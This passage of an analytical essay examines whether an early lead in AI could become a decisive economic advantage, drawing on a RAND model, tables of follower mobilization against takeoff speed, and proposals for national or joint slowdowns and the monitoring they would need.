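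A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would become easier to keep after a few months of full automation. No employee would know them, so spies would have nobody to recruit, and the leader's computers would become harder to attack as its AI improved. Even a small nation might then outgrow everyone else if it had a large enough head start and the others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. This argument is stronger for leaked research than for exports, because a buyer could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

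The followers' best answer is to form a large trading bloc of their own. They can also warn the leader's partners that some of them may be left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal members of the world economy can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who see this coming may refuse to take part, unless a shared ideology or a binding promise reassures them.

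A single company would find it harder. Forethought imagines one that controls nearly all of the world's best AI and has acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines. If these doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. But Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI is closer to one doubling a year, and at that rate the same growth would take nine years. By then, rivals would almost certainly have comparable AI, and the company's government would have had plenty of time to act.

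### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

RAND's Tobias Sytsma has modelled how a lead in AI could become a decisive economic advantage, one that reinforces itself and that followers can no longer close. The model tracks four gaps between a leading bloc and a following one. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses AI at work. The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centers and power, and the capital gap, c, covers other machines and buildings. The gaps are measured in logarithms, so zero means the two blocs are equal.

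After the leader's initial head start has faded, the first three gaps change as follows:

**dx/dt = λ₁x + β × min(z, h)**

**dz/dt = λ₂z + ρx − τ × max(z − h, 0)**

**dh/dt = λ₃h + μy**

The gap in income per person is y = 0.3c + 0.7(x + z), where c is the capital gap. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z. Capital follows income, either immediately or gradually.

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λ₁ is −0.14, imitation halves the technology gap in five years. If it is 0.5, better AI helps the leader improve its AI so much that the gap doubles in 1.4 years. The other constants describe how the gaps affect each other. Using AI widely generates experience that improves it (β), and better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware holds back deployment (τ).

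These links can widen a lead even when each gap would shrink by itself. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. For example, if the technology and deployment gaps each close at 20 percent a year, λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, so the lead grows. When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead spend its extra income on chips, use them to deploy more AI, learn from that deployment and earn still more.

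Sytsma simulated 4,000 combinations of assumptions over 20 years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about half, the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich per person as the follower, a gap that requires its income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In 96 percent of these runs, AI progress reinforced itself (λ₁ was positive). Those runs took about 10 years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the fastest took three. The other 4 percent, almost all driven by investment in hardware, took about 14.5 years.

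He then reran the cases heading for a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond once the gap reached fivefold. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and infrastructure and slows its research. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through standards, purchasing rules and similar measures.

| Response at a fivefold gap | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing AI progress | 100-fold gap avoided, without it |
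|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing progress and 6.9 years without it. Starting earlier helped, and with self-reinforcing progress, strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if the follower acted while the gap was still small.

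A simplified calculation shows why late action does so little. On the model's logarithmic scale, a fivefold gap is already a third of the way to a 100-fold one. If the income gap grew at the rate λ₁, and λ₁ were 0.5, it would cover the remaining distance in about 2.1 years. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, which would lengthen this to 2.4 years. If λ₁ were only 0.1, strong denial would lengthen the time from about 10 years to 26, beyond the end of the simulation.

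### Why RAND's percentages are not probabilities

The results describe how often each outcome occurred among the combinations of values that Sytsma chose to test. He drew each uncertain value evenly from a wide range, without claiming that every value in it was equally likely. The range for λ₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight draws have self-reinforcing AI progress built in before the simulation begins.

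That choice largely determines the main result. About 78 percent of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the others. If the chance of self-reinforcing progress were set at only 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, about 13 percent of runs would reach a 100-fold gap, instead of half.

The upper limit of 0.5 is mostly judgment. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research might speed up software progress. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals imitate it. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2.

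There is even less evidence for the links between technology and deployment. Both β and ρ range from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, whereas λ₁λ₂ is at most 0.108 when both gaps tend to close. The ranges therefore favour a growing lead whenever hardware is plentiful.

The success rates for denial depend on similar choices. Sytsma defined the strong policy as a cut of 0.06 in λ₁, along with changes to other values, and a real blockade might do more or less. The 92.8 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs. The results also depend on the assumption that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person can restrict the leader's access to chips. A coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands might manage that, but most other followers could not.

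The model leaves out several things that would help a follower. It has only two blocs, with no allies and no trade in goods, and it holds the follower's ability to imitate constant, however far behind the follower falls. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could eventually stabilise at a very large size instead of widening forever. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. Both assumptions favour a leader that deploys quickly.

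Income per person is also a poor measure of power over rivals. If the leader's income per person is five times the follower's, but the follower has four times as many people, the leader's total output is only 25 percent larger. Sytsma cautions that the model traces income gaps, not military or geopolitical power.

Sytsma and Forethought agree that a country could become dominant through growth alone, and that a lot depends on diffusion. They disagree about how big the leader has to be. In Forethought's analysis, the leader needs more than half of world output because the other countries can trade with each other, while in Sytsma's it can start out the same size as its rival and pull away after a head start of a few months. Forethought's condition seems more realistic for a world with many large economies.

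The industrial growth Binder describes would not by itself produce a 100-fold gap. If both sides double their output every year, a follower that starts two years late stays at a quarter of the leader's output. The gap grows further only if the leader keeps accelerating or stops the follower from building. Even if the follower did not grow, a leader that doubled its output every year would need nearly seven years to become 100 times as large.

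## What each pairing of mobilization time and takeoff time implies

A follower's chances depend on how it mobilizes and on how long the takeoff lasts. The table pairs three ways of mobilizing with three lengths of takeoff, for a follower that starts about six months behind. It assumes that the first sign appears soon after the takeoff begins and that nobody can check the leader once the takeoff ends. "Denial" here means defences strong enough to keep the leader from winning.

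| How the follower mobilizes | Takeoff of a few months | Takeoff of one to two years | Takeoff of many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect existing compute (weeks to months) | Parity is out of reach, because the leader finishes before a new model can catch up. Some denial is possible, because existing models can start finding security flaws within weeks. The only credible threat is one the follower already has. | A follower with about as many chips as the leader can come close to parity. Denial is likely in cyber operations, less so against new weapons. Existing threats probably hold. | Parity lasts only a year or two, because the leader keeps adding chips. Denial and threats can last longer but need new investment. |
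| Build new clusters (months to about two years) | Nothing new is within reach, because the chips arrive too late. Existing threats still count. | Denial is possible for a follower that builds very quickly. Parity also requires an enormous cluster. Existing threats can cover the wait. | All three are within reach for a follower that can buy chips, because it has time to build several data centers in turn. |
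| Create new chip supply (years) | Nothing new is within reach. Chipmaking countries could threaten to stop deliveries, but the leader can manage without new chips. | Parity and denial are out of reach unless work on the plants began before the first sign. Chipmaking countries can credibly threaten to stop deliveries. | All three are within reach for a large industrial country or bloc. |

A credible threat depends least on how the follower mobilizes, because a state with nuclear weapons already has one before it moves any chips. Over many years the leader could build missile defences, but the follower could also build submarines.

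The window for followers to mobilize can be longer or shorter than the takeoff. If the leader needs another year after a six-month takeoff to turn its AI into power, followers have about 18 months, similar to the middle column. If outsiders notice nothing for the first nine months of an 18-month takeoff, they have only nine months left.

### Redirecting chips in a six-month takeoff

Suppose a takeoff lasts from 1 January to 30 June 2030. The follower has 300,000 chips that it can move from its customers to training, and its government and developers have already agreed on what to do if a leader pulls away. The dates are invented, but the scenario also assumes six weeks of secrecy, which matches the time between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its system card.

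| Date in 2030 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The leader starts using AI that does most of its research |
| 12 February | Outsiders learn about it |
| 26 February | The follower decides to respond |
| 12 March | The follower finishes moving its chips |
| 29 April | The follower completes a 48-day training run the size of Grok 4's |
| 29 May | The follower finishes reinforcement learning and testing |
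| 29 June | The follower has the new model working in its most important networks |
| 30 June | The leader's takeoff ends |

The follower finishes with one day to spare, although every step goes about as fast as it plausibly could. One extra month for a vote in parliament would make the follower too late. It also doesn't reach parity with the leader. If its lag stays at six months, its AI at the end of June is about as good as the leader's was on 1 January.

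The follower might do better to skip training and use all 300,000 chips to run more copies of the model it already has on 12 March, which can look for flaws in the follower's software. Technicians would then have more than three months to install the fixes, rather than one month. The older model would miss some flaws that the leader's AI can find, but it would be useful much sooner.

Without a plan, the follower would hardly get started. If noticing and deciding took three months each, as in the earlier example, it would not commit itself until 12 August, six weeks after the takeoff ended.

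### New clusters in a two-year takeoff

Now suppose the takeoff lasts from 1 January 2030 to 31 December 2031, and the first sign appears on 1 February 2030. The follower has too few chips and must build a data center. An ordinary builder takes 18 months to get a first cluster running, which is the estimate for an American site with its own power. A fast builder takes eight months, as xAI did with Colossus 2. Training then takes six months, and deployment takes three more.

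| Step | Ordinary builder | Fast builder | Fast builder with a plan made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | 1 February 2030 | 1 February 2030 | 1 February 2030 |
| Decision made | 1 August 2030 | 1 August 2030 | 1 March 2030 |
| First cluster running | 1 February 2032 | 1 April 2031 | 1 November 2030 |
| Model trained | 1 August 2032 | 1 October 2031 | 1 May 2031 |
| Model deployed | 1 November 2032 | 1 January 2032 | 1 August 2031 |

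The ordinary builder switches on its first chips a month after the takeoff has ended, and the fast builder is a day late. Only the follower with a plan is ready before the end, with five months left. Fast construction saves ten months, compared with five for the plan, but the plan costs far less.

A follower that finishes in time may still be far from parity, because the leader is building too. If the size of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it grows 2.4-fold between the first sign and the day the fast builder with a plan switches on its cluster. By the time the ordinary builder switches on its cluster, it has grown about elevenfold.

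The fast builder with a plan would have about 40 percent of the compute of a leader with a record-sized site. If research speeds up with the square root of compute, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, and both sides have equally good AI, that builder would do research about two-thirds as fast as the leader, and the ordinary builder less than a third as fast. To stay six months behind without copying anything, the fast builder with a plan would need half the leader's compute, slightly more than it would have.

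### How the two times are linked

The nine cells are not equally likely, because the takeoff and the follower's mobilization both depend on how much AI progress needs new chips.

If takeoff requires many more chips, the leader has to wait for them as well. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which better software and chip designs don't accelerate progress unless AI and robots also build more chip plants. Since these plants take years to build, progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, though it could eventually become extremely fast. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent if AI automates software and chip design, and at 90 percent if it automates chip production as well.

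The gradual scenario belongs in the right-hand column of the first table, where new clusters and plants matter a lot. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger part in this scenario than in a software takeoff, because they have the industry and permissive regulation to expand quickly. Forethought also expects power to be more widely spread.

If progress needs few new chips, the takeoff is shorter and favours whoever already has the most chips and the best methods. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software becomes at least a million times as efficient within months. A data center that opens a year later is then almost useless. A stolen method that makes training ten times as efficient, however, helps a follower as much as ten times as many chips would, and a spy can deliver it in days.

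Forethought's bumpy takeoff would give followers another chance. Those that missed the first thousandfold gain in software could scale up while everyone waits for better chips. But during the wait, the leader could use its better AI to design chips and plan factories, so the followers would still start behind.

Gan's model assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's research compute works half as fast. If compute mattered more and the pace grew in proportion to it, the follower would work a quarter as fast. If compute mattered less and the pace grew with its fourth root, the follower would work about 70 percent as fast. A follower that is short of chips therefore falls behind fastest when compute matters most, but that is also when it probably has the most time to get more chips.

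The link between compute's importance and takeoff speed complicates the case for export controls. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models" and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. If compute is that important, restricting China's supply is a powerful measure, but the takeoff would probably also be slower, which would give China more time to expand its own chip production. In a fast software takeoff, the chips each side already owns matter greatly and later deliveries hardly matter, so controls would have to start years before the takeoff to do much good.

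A follower's own AI may speed up its mobilization by searching intelligence reports for early signs, drafting contracts and permit applications, planning construction, and adapting old software to a new model. But it could not make a turbine factory produce ten times as much. If AI halved the time that the fast builder without a plan spends on noticing, deciding and deploying, while construction and training took as long as before, that builder's mobilization time would fall from 23 months to 18.5.

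Better AI helps the leader in the same way, and the leader can order its next turbines and chips while the follower is still deciding. A follower's AI is therefore most useful for work with a fixed endpoint, such as securing its networks, and less useful for catching up in scale with a leader that is also speeding up.

### Where the main positions fall

People who expect a single winner are usually thinking of the left-hand column. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". They also quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch deck, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Rivals were still catching up in 2026, when Kimi K3 was about five months behind and American companies kept overtaking one another, but it is too early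 to call that prediction wrong.

If the takeoff lasted many years, Aschenbrenner would have to concede that a lead of months matters little, because rivals would have time to build clusters and perhaps chip plants. A leader that had taken safety risks to get those months would have gained very little. Aschenbrenner could still expect the side with more compute to win, but that side would have to keep its advantage through years of construction by its rivals.

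Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with "sole possession of superintelligence" to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They hope that threats of sabotage will stop any country from gaining such an advantage. This could work even in a takeoff of a few months, because sabotage doesn't require new chips. If the takeoff lasted only weeks, or rivals didn't notice it, the threat would come too late.

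Christiano expects gradual change, with power spread among many actors. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, he said that a coalition able to compete with the leading project would "look much like the world economy", with people trading and investing much as they do now. That fits the right-hand column, where investors have time to move money into chips. If the takeoff lasted only months, most of the world's resources wouldn't help a coalition compete, because only the chips already running would matter, and a few developers use a large share of those.

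Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly. Amadori and colleagues place views like this in a broader group they call the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks but not to produce weapons that would let one country defeat all the others.

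A fast takeoff inside AI laboratories would show that AI can improve much faster than people adopt it, which would refute part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They could still be right that a leader needs years to put its AI to use in factories and armed forces, which would leave followers a long time to respond even after a short takeoff. The rest of their view would also be refuted if a leader could win by cyberattack, or by disabling its rivals' nuclear weapons, before many people had adopted its AI.

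In Kokotajlo's revised view, one of the intermediate ones, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive in a gradual takeoff but would be hard to keep. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He seems to assume a takeoff of a year or two, long enough for democracies to use their lead but too short for China to catch up. If the takeoff lasted ten years, the lead could run out first. If it lasted weeks, diplomats would have no time to use the lead.

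China may be preparing for slower change. As evidence, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points to China's calm about the possibility that American AI could be one or two years ahead. China's advantage in humanoid robots and drones would look much less impressive if American models reached superintelligence first. In a takeoff of many years, robots and factories could be worth more than a one-year lead in software.

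### Whether slowing the leader widens the window

If the leader slows down, the takeoff lasts longer, which may move followers into a better column of the table. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research can keep up. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He is not asking companies to stop training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

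An extra year would make a large difference to the followers in the examples. The ordinary builder deployed its model ten months after the two-year takeoff ended. With another year, it would deploy the model two months before the takeoff ended.

Anyone who hopes that rivals will check the leader should want followers to use the time this way, but Amodei does not want China to do so. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he combines the slowdown with restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. If these worked, the window would be a year longer, but China would also need longer to mobilize, so American and allied followers would gain the most.

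The pauses in 2026 were too short to help followers much. OpenAI restarted its large training run three weeks after it restricted internal work on Astra. Even if all its research had stopped for those three weeks, Gan's values imply that a follower six months behind would have closed only about 9 percent of the capability gap. The pause doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI much either, since it had the model behind its Navier–Stokes result within days of the restart.

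A company that paused for longer could lose its lead without giving followers more time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow only itself. One that pauses alone might set its work back by years without making anyone safer. Another company would become the leader, and followers would have to check it instead. Investors also push against a pause. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and it argues that this money is a bet on speed.

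### What rivals would do with the time

A government can slow all its companies at once, but foreign rivals could use that time to catch up. How much they gain depends on how much they learn from the leader, since a slower leader would give them less to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely.

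ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. The first, limiting compute or the use of AI in research, would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute, so giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than one might expect. The second is delaying the release of finished models. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or even grow.

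Holding back releases wouldn't slow research inside the leading company, though. Followers would find out later what the leader has, so they could have less time to respond.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development. It concludes that slowing down at home can gain "at most a year or so", the low end of what Amodei wants. It also says that slowing down could increase the US lead, because China might currently steal the best American models soon after companies train them, and companies could use the extra time to improve their security.

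A year's halt may delay the end of the takeoff by much less than a year, because chips keep arriving during the halt. If the leader in *Agreements Have a Clock* halts for a year at the start, it needs only 11.2 months to complete the takeoff after resuming. It finishes at about month 23 instead of month 18, a delay of only about five months.

A two-year halt gains a little more than a year, but the takeoff then lasts 6.5 months. Followers would have two years to prepare but would then face a takeoff about as short as those in the left-hand column. These figures assume that compute keeps doubling every six months during the halt. A leader that also stopped adding chips would gain the full length of its halt.

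A leader could also slow down without stopping, for example by using 5 percent of its compute for research on stronger AI and 25 percent for safety research. In Gan's main case, this leader stays ahead until the end, but its lead shrinks from 12 months at the start to 4.5 months at its smallest, measured by how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader halted.

The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather slow the later part of a takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and also most helpful for safety research. One way to do this is to limit how much risk a company may take each month. In Gan's model, a limit like this lets a follower that doesn't slow down come within 1.5 months of the leader while both have very capable AI. That helps the balance of power, but the follower's less cautious project adds to the danger.

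### Slowing down together

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that one country can slow down for long enough to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that this would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for negotiations. If they failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

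The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), spread power across more companies and countries. The delay would give followers the many years they need to build new chip plants.

Neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed Amodei's proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more worried about a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. If that is right, telling Beijing about dangerous incidents could do more to bring about a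 joint slowdown than further export controls. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed.

If both countries agreed to pause, the agreement would become harder to enforce over time. The gap in capability would stay the same, but each side would have more chips, so a country that cheated could advance faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond, so both countries have to pay for more monitoring.

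In Gan's example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. Catch-up time shrinks regardless of the costs and benefits, as long as both sides keep adding chips.

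The monitoring could be difficult. As The New Indian Express notes, satellites can count missiles, but a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside. A 1987 agreement set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites. The AI Futures Project also worries that chips stored up during a pause could cause a very fast takeoff if the pause agreement collapsed. It suggests that each side should be able to destroy the other's compute if that happens.

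A joint pause is hardest to enforce between rivals of similar strength, although a strong follower is also better able to check the leader without one. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader could catch up 4.4 months after the pause starts, which is too soon for the agreement to work at Gan's normal cost of monitoring.
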